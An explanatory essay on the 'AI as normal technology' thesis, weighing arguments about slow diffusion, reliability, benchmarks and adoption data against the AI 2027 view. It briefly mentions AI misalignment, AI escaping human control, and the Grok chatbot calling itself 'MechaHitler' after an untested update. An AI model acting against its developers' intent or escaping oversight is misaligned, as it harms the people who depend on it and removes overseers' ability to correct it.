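# Slow diffusion and institutional adaptation in the case for AI as normal technology

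## What is the normal-technology view of AI?

The normal-technology view is that artificial intelligence is a powerful general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, and that people can keep control of it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of about 15,000 words that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Kapoor was a doctoral candidate there when the essay appeared. They also wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book about AI products that do not do what their sellers promise, and they plan to publish a book-length version of the essay in 2027.

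Narayanan and Kapoor's account relies heavily on change being gradual. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they expect people, firms and governments to adjust along the way. It is unclear how much of their reassurance about the risks of AI would hold if either expectation were wrong.

The word "normal" has caused some confusion. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that it does not mean mundane, and that AI may transform cognitive work as earlier machines transformed physical work. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, replied that a technology on the scale of electricity still seems, in some senses, pretty abnormal. The word makes more sense as a contrast with the belief that AI is an exception to the history of technology, a new kind of agent that may soon surpass humanity and escape its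 control. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed the pair's work for Jotwell in June 2026, thinks the label is mainly useful for putting the burden of proof on people who expect the coming decades to be unlike anything before. That is a fair account of where the argument starts, but a burden of proof only settles what to believe in the absence of evidence, and evidence about AI has been arriving quickly.

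### The essay and its aims

In Part I of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the large economic and social effects of AI will take decades, because speed limits (constraints outside the model itself) apply at every step between a laboratory result and a changed workplace. Part II sketches a world with far more advanced AI, in which more and more human work consists of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. Part III covers the risks of accidents, arms races, misuse, and misalignment, by which they mean an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user. It also covers slower social harms such as rising inequality and the decline of the free press, but leaves out military AI. In Part IV, on policy, they favour resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful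 AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI as a tool, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat the technology. Someone could agree that today's systems are tools but doubt that they will stay so, or could reject the prediction and still think that governments should regulate AI through ordinary channels. Combining these claims also makes the view harder to refute. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that human choices could still produce radically different futures, including ones they consider unlikely. A fast and disruptive decade would count against their prediction, but they could still maintain that people should have chosen differently.

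Narayanan and Kapoor present slow change as the median outcome. They decline to attach probabilities to it or to any other outcome because they think nobody has a sound basis for such numbers. An insurer can price car accidents from a long record of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from a precise model of the game. AI catastrophe has no comparable record or model, so published estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a reasonable objection to false precision, but a median doesn't show how likely the extremes are, and policy on catastrophic risk is mostly concerned with the extremes. A reader could accept slow change as the most plausible forecast and still want to know what would happen if it turned out to be wrong.

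Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they dispute that greater capability automatically brings greater power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. An AI system that can do more in a test does not thereby gain access to bank accounts, laboratories or power stations, and they want people to guard that access. When interest in their essay rose after the release of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that disappointed many users in 2025, they called the reaction strange. Their forecast of slow effects assumes that capabilities may keep advancing rapidly, so they think neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the forecast.

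Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems in a loop, would produce superintelligence. They argue that many obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the systems themselves, so better technical design cannot remove them. In a footnote, however, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

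### From a language model to a changed profession

The argument depends on distinguishing several stages, which can be illustrated with law, the example Ohm uses in his review. Suppose a company trains a new language model, a program that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text, and the model handles contracts and court opinions better than earlier ones. This is invention, the development of new AI methods and models that improve what AI can do. Innovation is building products and applications with such models, as when a software firm connects the model to a database of cases, adds a way to check citations, and sells the result to lawyers as a research tool.

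Adoption is a decision by one person, team or firm to use the technology. A lawyer who tries the research tool and keeps it has adopted it, and so has a firm that buys it for a whole department. Diffusion is the social process by which adoption spreads and deepens, and it includes changes to work, organisations, norms and laws. For the research tool, diffusion would mean that most firms use it for serious work and find new ways to train junior lawyers, who once learned by doing the research, and to bill for work that no longer takes many hours. Courts might also have to revise their rules on filings.

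In a keynote lecture in Seoul in July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. In early adoption, people learn to use a new product within their existing jobs. Adaptation is the reorganisation of the work itself, which he expects to take decades. He said that it has not really started even in software engineering, where workers took up AI coding tools early. The two stages can have opposing effects. A research tool saves a lawyer time, but Narayanan observes that AI has also made it easier to file lawsuits, which creates more work for lawyers. Counting the lawyers who use the tool would not reveal this added work.

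Deployment is separate from all of these. It means making an AI system available or putting it to work, inside or outside the company that built it, and it can happen long before diffusion. The maker of the legal research tool could switch on a new model for every customer in one afternoon, and most of those customers might ignore it for a year. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion" and accuse people who describe AI adoption as unprecedentedly rapid of confusing the two. They grant that deployment has become much faster. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had to wait for cheaper computers and faster connections, and learned as they waited, whereas a new AI capability now reaches its potential users at once.

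Deployment can also be hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, stay in circulation even if the developer later wants to withdraw it.

### The thesis restated

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor summarised their thesis. They wrote that a long causal chain connects gains in AI capability to effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Individuals, organisations and policymakers therefore have many points of leverage and can worry less about how fast capabilities improve. Many limits on what AI systems can do are external to those systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should stay external.

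In the legal example, the developer, the maker of the research tool, the partners of each law firm, their insurers, the professional bodies that discipline lawyers, and the judges all stand between the new model and any effect on justice. Each of them can refuse, delay or set conditions. If the tool invents court cases, a firm can stop using it and a judge can penalise the lawyer who relied on it, even if no one knows how to fix the model.

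Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim, and many of their readers find it almost tautological. It probably is weak as a claim about causes, since it is hard to think of a powerful technology that changed society without passing through products and users. But a process with six steps can still finish in a month if each step is quick. And a point of leverage is useful only to someone who notices it in time, has the authority to act, and does act. The restated thesis becomes reassuring when it is combined with two further beliefs, one about speed and one about what institutions do with the time. The wording also creates a difficulty, because if risks arise at deployment, and deployment is now almost instantaneous, some risks might arrive well before diffusion has gone far.

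The best-known rival view appeared in the same month as the essay. AI 2027 is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, who expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI systems automate AI research, and to transform the world radically within about a decade. Later in 2025, members of both teams published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until such systems exist, and that the world would not be normal at all if someone developed and deployed them within ten years. They disagree about how likely that is. Three members of the AI 2027 team gave median dates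 of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The deeper disagreement is about what limits progress. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. The AI 2027 team expects automated research to produce rapid gains.

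### Two premises and how to test them

At the start of Part I, Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether AI progress will be gradual, "allowing people and institutions to adapt", or will come in jumps that cause massive disruption. The question combines the premise that AI spreads slowly with the premise that institutions (regulators, professions and organisations) use the time to change their rules and practices in ways that keep the harms of AI in check.

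Slow diffusion makes institutional adaptation easier but does not guarantee it, so each premise needs its own test. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although the drawbacks have been apparent for decades. Conversely, a regulator with good information and clear legal powers might cope with a technology that spread in three years.

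A premise is load-bearing if the conclusion no longer follows without it. Slow diffusion is load-bearing for the claim that courts will have time to write rules for AI-drafted filings before most law firms submit them, because nothing else supports that claim. It is irrelevant to the claim that a lawyer who signs an AI-drafted filing is answerable for its contents, which follows from the rules of the profession however many firms use the tool.

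An argument that fails the test may still have a true conclusion, which another argument could support. A conclusion that never mentions diffusion may still depend on it indirectly, because it may rely on institutions being ready, and their readiness may depend on slow diffusion. Many conclusions would only become weaker, as when a regulator arrives late but still limits part of the damage. The essay is also hard to test because Narayanan and Kapoor say they set out to state a worldview and not to defend a proposition, so some of the arguments have to be reconstructed first.

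Whether the conclusions depend on slow diffusion matters most for safety. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of slow effects on jobs but is much more worried about the risks. They answer that their safety case does not depend on the speed of diffusion. If they are right, their safety conclusions should hold without the premise that diffusion is slow.

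The premises could fail through fast diffusion or a capability jump, and either could happen without the other. Fast diffusion means that AI enters many consequential tasks within a few years instead of decades. For example, law firms might hand most of their drafting to existing tools faster than courts or professional bodies could respond. A capability jump is a rise in what AI can do that is large relative to the time others have to prepare. For example, a single company might train a model that only its own staff can use and that finds serious flaws in common software.

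Because the definition of a jump refers to preparation time, the same advance can be a jump for some people and not for others. A large technology company might repair its software within days of learning of a new kind of attack, while a small hospital might need a year. A jump also doesn't require a break in the trend. According to Asterisk, AI 2027 forecasts progress that is continuous but still far too fast for comfort.

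In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that sudden improvements in AI methods are certainly possible, but argue that these do not translate directly into economic effects, because someone must still build products and others must still adopt them. This is a strong reply to worries about mass unemployment, but a weaker one where a single capable user could do serious damage alone. By July 2026 Narayanan had attached a condition to the whole framework. He said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that it is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

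## Why would AI take decades to spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because several obstacles limit how quickly a laboratory result can change a workplace. Narayanan's World Bank slides, which share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, list these obstacles stage by stage, including unreliable products, the time users need to learn, safety concerns, and the slow pace at which firms reorganise and governments rewrite laws. Faster laboratory progress doesn't shorten the later stages unless better models also help with those.

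### From a model to a product

Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in AI methods as a ladder, on which each rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do something new. Before machine learning, a programmer had to devise rules for every task. Machine learning replaced the rules with examples, and large language models have made a translation app almost trivial to build. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, was given little more than a description of chess and learned the game in a few hours by playing against itself. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this trend has not reached consequential applications that are hard to simulate and in which errors do serious harm.

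*AI as Normal Technology* uses the self-driving car as its main example. Engineers improved the cars until they could drive in more realistic conditions, then used the better data from those drives to improve them again. AlphaZero learned through a similar loop, but the cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much driving a company could add in each round. In a published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss the same problem for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, such as booking travel. In Cotra's paraphrase of Narayanan's point, developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime.

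Ordinary offices have a milder version of this problem. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, learned from experience and never written down. A clerk may know which invoices need a phone call before payment, but a model trained on the firm's documents will not learn this. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect developers to repeat the learning loop in each sector and, for complex tasks, in each organisation. Firms may also refuse to share sensitive data, and privacy law may forbid hospitals from sharing it, which limits how much an AI company can learn from many customers at once.

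Even a very good general model needs a lot of ordinary software around it. Social media recommendation systems use increasingly general machine learning, but programmers still write on the order of a million lines of code by hand for their business rules, user interfaces and other parts. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to dispute a popular reading of the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. They accept the lesson for AI methods but think it has never been close to true for products. The example is weaker than it was in 2025, because AI systems now write much more code.

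### The gap between capability and reliability

An AI system can be capable of a task without being reliable at it, and the gap grows with the length of the task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the result. Its chance of completing a 100-step task correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A firm that handed over the whole task after seeing an excellent demonstration of a single step would usually get a failed result.

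The same calculation shows how quickly the gap could close. At 99.9% per step, the agent would finish about 90% of its 100-step tasks, so a tenfold cut in errors would turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Real agents can also fix some of their mistakes, and if the first agent corrected half of its errors, it would succeed about 61% of the time. The gap is a good reason to distrust impressive demonstrations, but it doesn't by itself show that the remaining work will take decades.

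In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether AI agents are becoming more reliable. The team, which includes Narayanan, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear safety and defined twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with rephrased instructions, changed data formats and broken tools. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

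Their measure of outcome consistency distinguishes between agents with the same average accuracy. If an agent completes a task in a fraction p of its runs, its score for the task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has 90% accuracy and a consistency score of 1, and its users can learn which task to do themselves. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each task has the same accuracy but a consistency score of only 0.64, and its users have to check all its work.

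Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a flight booking. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also paraphrased the instructions, altered data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

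Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models gave more accurate confidence estimates and broke fewer rules, but consistency stayed low, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. On GAIA, some of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

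These results support the claim that capability can improve faster than reliability, though they come from only two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up. An AI model also judged the rule violations, which adds some uncertainty. Two years of slow improvement are not enough to predict the next ten, and reliability can improve noticeably once developers work on it, as calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) has.

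The gap also slows automation much more than it slows people using AI to help with their existing work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

### Why test scores predict economic use poorly

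Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, miss practical skills as well as reliability. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the exam overemphasises knowledge of the law, which suits a language model, and underemphasises practical skills. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because it has clear right answers. Preparing a filing is hard to score because it involves strategy on which good lawyers disagree, but automating this kind of work would change the profession most.

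This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. It affects forecasts too. The forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and its forecasters gave a 95% chance that AI would reach it by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor think meeting this definition would be weak evidence that AI could replace a professional worker. They prefer uplift studies, in which professionals use a real product under realistic conditions, and say these generally show modest benefits. They acknowledge that a few occupations, including copywriting and translation, have had substantial job losses.

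Radiology illustrates how a job can survive even when AI performs its central task well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Narayanan notes that projections now show the profession growing for decades, and that nobody seems to have explained this growth by identifying something radiologists do better than AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If so, testing a model on every task radiologists do would not show whether a hospital could do without them.

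The AI 2027 team disagrees with this argument less than it may seem. In their joint statement in Asterisk, both sides expect AI systems to match or exceed human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Both also accept that high scores overstate practical usefulness, though they disagree about how much. The AI 2027 team treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence about how soon AI could automate AI research. That is a fair use of a test whose tasks closely resemble the job, and the bar exam example is not evidence against it.

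If no test score can count as evidence against slow diffusion, the forecast is hard to check until the economy has already changed. As a partial answer, Narayanan and Kapoor plan to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that identifies when agents become capable enough to have large effects in particular fields. They say that reaching that point would be a much harder test of their claims about non-technical barriers.

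### From a product to its first users

Even a product that works can take a long time to spread, especially where mistakes hurt people. In an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or future, such as who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of mistreatment. Most of these systems still used decades-old statistics, mainly regression on a small number of hand-picked variables. Few used more complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models.

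Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave outside testing. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In old records, the tool could therefore flag cases that a doctor had already diagnosed, but an early warning has to come before the doctor starts treatment.

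Hospitals have good reason to be careful after a failure like that, and regulators add to their caution. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that diffusion will stay slow in highly consequential tasks for these reasons. The survey shows a long lag, but safety may not explain all of it. If complex models add little accuracy to predictions of a person's future, agencies have little reason to replace a simple formula, and their slowness is weaker evidence of how fast a technology with larger benefits would spread.

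In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, members of the AI 2027 team reply that the survey reflects the 2010s and is out of date. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool in those years needed meetings, a contract, specialists to connect the tool to its records, and training for its doctors. Now a doctor can ask a general chatbot what a treatment plan is missing, without needing a decision from the hospital. The team argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads, and that a survey of hospitals and courts covers only the most cautious. As an example of aggressive deployment, they cite the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and was soon back in service with millions of users.

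Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even in medicine most uses are mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. They think asking for a second opinion is more serious but still sensible, since even an unreliable system can help a doctor catch errors. Malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation all discourage doctors from handing over decisions to AI. This reply works for delegated decisions, but it also means accepting that AI can now reach the consulting room quickly. The remaining limit on how fast ordinary users adopt AI is the time they need to learn where it helps, where it fails, and which habits to change.

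### From first users to changed organisations

The longest delay in Narayanan and Kapoor's account comes after people start using a technology. Their historical model is the electrification of factories. They rely on the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882.

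In steam factories, a large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, so owners had to place machines where the shaft could reach them. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with an electric motor and left the rest as it was. They found that this did not make their factories substantially more efficient.

The gains from electricity came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines along a production line in the order of the work. This required new factory layouts and new ways of controlling the process and organising the workforce. Workers had more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train them differently. Nobody knew in advance how best to arrange a factory once power was available anywhere in it, and firms in many industries spent decades finding out by experiment.

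AI adoption resembles electrification in the need to reorganise work, but much less in the need for new equipment. Factory owners had to wait for power stations and wiring, and had money tied up in buildings designed for steam, whereas an office can start using a new model the day it is released. But a firm that adds a chatbot to its old routine may still resemble a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor without changing its layout. Narayanan and Kapoor say that computers and the internet also took several decades to have their full effect, but a few historical cases cannot show that every general-purpose technology must take as long.

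Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI often speeds up parts of a process that aren't causing the delay. Earlier software has already made many office tasks quick, and the remaining delays often come from regulation or other external constraints. A building project that needs 20 days for drawings and then 80 for a permit would still take 80 days if AI made the drawings instantly. In law and scientific research, competition may cancel some of the gains, as when both sides in a lawsuit use the time they save to produce more documents.

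In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that once machines do a task, its cost and value fall relative to human labour, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. If AI drafts a contract for almost nothing, clients will pay little for drafts and spend more of their legal budget on negotiation or advice. A list of today's economically valuable tasks would then overstate how much of the economy AI had automated, because the automated tasks would account for a smaller share of spending. AI is therefore unlikely to automate a large part of the economy all at once.

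The argument holds only if people remain better than AI at something others will pay for. According to the joint statement in Asterisk, both sides expect that workers can switch tasks until strong AGI exists, and accept that strong AGI would be better than the workers at switching to the next task.

### Could better AI remove the speed limits?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI's effects will be slow "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". They also doubt that progress will be that fast, because AI researchers have a history of crowding around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

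Suppose that inventing a capability takes two years, building products takes three, early adoption takes five, and reorganisation takes twenty. Instant invention would shorten the whole process from 30 years to 28. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that faster invention would do little to speed up AI's spread, but it assumes that the later stages take the same time however good the models become. If the same progress produced a model that built its own products and that people could use without explanation, the process would take about 20 years, and less if the model also helped firms reorganise.

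The AI Futures Project disputes this assumption, arguing that a sufficiently general and humanlike AI system is "near-trivial to integrate" into existing work, with people consulting it as a lawyer consults a paralegal. A more capable agent could do the integration itself. It could read a firm's files, ask the staff about what nobody wrote down, write the missing software and show people how to use the result. On this view, most of the work of adopting AI is cognitive work that better AI would take over.

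The writers make a similar argument about driving. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. Self-driving cars needed two decades, but that may reflect how much data current AI requires. An AI system that learned from fewer examples could go through the loop much faster, and the writers see no reason why AI should remain less data-efficient than people. This is a strong reply to the claim that learning must be slow. But a teenager who learns quickly still has to pass a test and get insurance, and a car company that trained a good AI driver overnight would still have to persuade other people that it was safe.

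Narayanan and Kapoor reply, as they do to the AI 2027 team in the Asterisk statement, that nobody can build strong AGI entirely in a laboratory. If they are right, the speed limits would also apply to developing the agent that was supposed to remove them. The claim about arbitrarily fast methods therefore depends on the belief that fast progress in methods cannot by itself produce such an agent.

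An AI assistant that needed no adjustment to its surroundings would weaken the case for slow diffusion. A commenter in *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls Narayanan conceding that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The GAIA results from Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the models they tested did not yet meet that standard reliably.

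Even an agent that met that standard would leave some limits on how fast AI spreads, because some of those limits are not work that somebody has to do.

| Speed limit | What better AI could do about it |
|---|---|
| Building products around a model | Write and test most of the software |
| Unreliable agents | Make fewer errors and repair more of them |
| Training users | Work from plain instructions and explain itself |
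| Tacit knowledge | Learn from fewer examples, given access to the workplace |
| Reorganising work | Propose a new arrangement, which managers and staff must still accept |
| Physical trials | Choose better candidates, without shortening the time needed to observe the effects |
| Law and liability | Draft rules and contracts, without the authority to pass a law or bear legal responsibility |
| Consent | Give people reasons, without being able to agree for them |

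Better AI could remove many of the limits in the first three rows, which are the ones that hold back ordinary office work. The last three matter most in medicine, transport and public administration. A drug that might cause harm after two years needs a trial of at least two years, however capable its designer. Narayanan and Kapoor add that experiments on people and with economic policy have social downsides, and that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale them up rapidly. The case that AI will take decades to spread is therefore much stronger for hospitals than for software companies or advertising agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the pace to vary by sector.

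However, people may still remove limits that better AI cannot. A government can waive a trial or weaken liability, and patients can ask a chatbot instead of a doctor. The AI Futures Project also expects very advanced AI to help its owners influence officials and cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that such limits should stay external to AI systems is advice as well as a forecast. In the most consequential uses, institutions are thus part of the reason diffusion is slow, so they can't assume that slow diffusion will give them extra time. If a health ministry allowed diagnostic software into hospitals without trials, it would spread faster, but the ministry would lose one of its main ways of finding out whether the software works.

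## How fast is AI being adopted?

Estimates of how fast AI is spreading differ widely, mostly because people count different things. Access is the number of people or firms that could use an AI system. Use is the number that actually did so in some period. Intensity is how often they use it, for how long, and for how much of their work. Use in consequential tasks is use for work where a mistake can seriously harm someone, such as choosing a medical treatment or deciding a legal case.

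Suppose a hospital gives all 1,000 of its employees access to a chatbot, and 400 of them use it in a given week. Access is 100%, and use is 40%. If each of the 400 uses it for one hour of a 40-hour week, AI assists only 1% of the hospital's working time. If they use it only for letters and meeting minutes, its use in treatment decisions is zero. Deployment gives employees access, but the other three measures depend on whether and how they use it.

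### How many people use AI

In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Access is no longer the main obstacle to adoption for much of the world's population. But a weekly user may be a lawyer who drafts with ChatGPT all day or someone who asks it for one recipe.

Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey of US adults as evidence of slow adoption. It found that 40% used generative AI, programs that produce text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Most people used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The survey's researchers estimated that this would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a 25% gain in each assisted hour.

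The economists behind that survey have repeated it every quarter. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the share of adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The series starts higher than the essay's 40%, so comparing that figure with the latest one would exaggerate the growth. Use at work is less common. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% over the same period.

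Measured by the number of users, generative AI is being adopted fast. The original survey compared generative AI, which reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, with personal computers, which reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores hours of use and the high price of a computer. This is a good objection, since a household that bought a computer probably meant to use it, whereas opening a free chatbot takes no commitment. But the low price is also a real difference between the two technologies, and it removes one of the obstacles that slowed the adoption of computers.

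### How much people use it

The FRED Blog also reports that generative AI assisted 6.3% of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024, and that the share of work hours it saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. For a workforce averaging 40 hours a week, the 2026 figures equal about two and a half assisted hours and 53 minutes saved per worker each week. Workers estimated the savings themselves, so the numbers are approximate. The figures cannot be compared directly with the essay's range of 0.5% to 3.5%, because the researchers changed their questions about time after August 2024.

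The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but the researchers' own working paper, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), gives less support for this. It found that average weekly hours among people who use generative AI for work had been flat since November 2024, so most of the growth in assisted hours seems to come from new users.

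Other surveys also find many light users. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 employees. Half used AI at work, 28% used it at least a few times a week, and 13% used it daily. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

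These numbers support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present, but they are much weaker evidence about the future. The share of work hours assisted by AI grew by about half in less than two years. If it keeps adding the same number of percentage points each year, it will take 30 to 35 years to reach 50%. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve fitted to the same two values, with growth that speeds up before it slows down, it will take about nine or ten years. The data cover too short a period to show which path adoption is following.

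### How many firms use it

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by businesses. It sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and surveys each one again every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and office work.

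The wording of the question makes a large difference to the results. Around 12% of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes to the narrower question in September 2025, and around 30% answered yes to the broader one by February 2026. Because the questions differ, these figures don't show that AI use doubled in five months. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing an apparent decline in AI adoption among large firms. The share of large firms answering yes to the broader question then rose to about 41% by October 2026, so the apparent decline was a poor predictor of adoption over the following year.

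On the broader question, about 18% of all US firms used AI in November 2025, according to Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026). *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, gives 22% for July 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists every result from the Census survey and shows that use reached 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The Census Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order, and the next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%. The new name seems to have made little difference so far, but 24.6% is the last value strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

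Surveys of workers give much higher numbers than surveys of firms. A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to the technology news site TechInformed. All three figures could be roughly right, because a survey of firms counts a bakery with three employees as much as a bank, but large firms use AI more and employ far more people. In a Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weighting firms by number of employees raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%. The paper also found that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not formally adopted it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), think that survey design explains more of the gap between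 firm and worker surveys than economics does.

### When would most firms use AI?

A common way to extend such figures is to fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that many technologies have roughly followed as they spread. It rises slowly at first, is steepest at 50%, and flattens as it approaches 100%. If p is the share of firms using AI and follows this curve, L = ln(p / (1 − p)) increases by the same amount every month, so two observations are enough to calculate the curve.

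With 18% in November 2025 and 22% eight months later, the steps are:

- At 18%, L = ln(0.18 / 0.82) = −1.516.
- At 22%, L = ln(0.22 / 0.78) = −1.266.
- L therefore increases by 0.251 in eight months, or about 0.0313 a month.
- At 50%, L = 0, which takes another 1.266 / 0.0313 months, or about 40. This gives the end of 2029.
- At 90%, L = 2.197, which takes 3.463 / 0.0313 months from July 2026, or about 110. This gives late 2035.

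These dates are less precise than they look because the percentages are rounded. A reported 18% could be anything from 17.5% to just under 18.5%, and the figure at the other end could be off by as much. The two-week results for November 2025 were in fact 17.3% and 17.2%, which round to 17%.

| Values used | 50% of firms | 90% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 18% and 22%, eight months apart | End of 2029 | Late 2035 |
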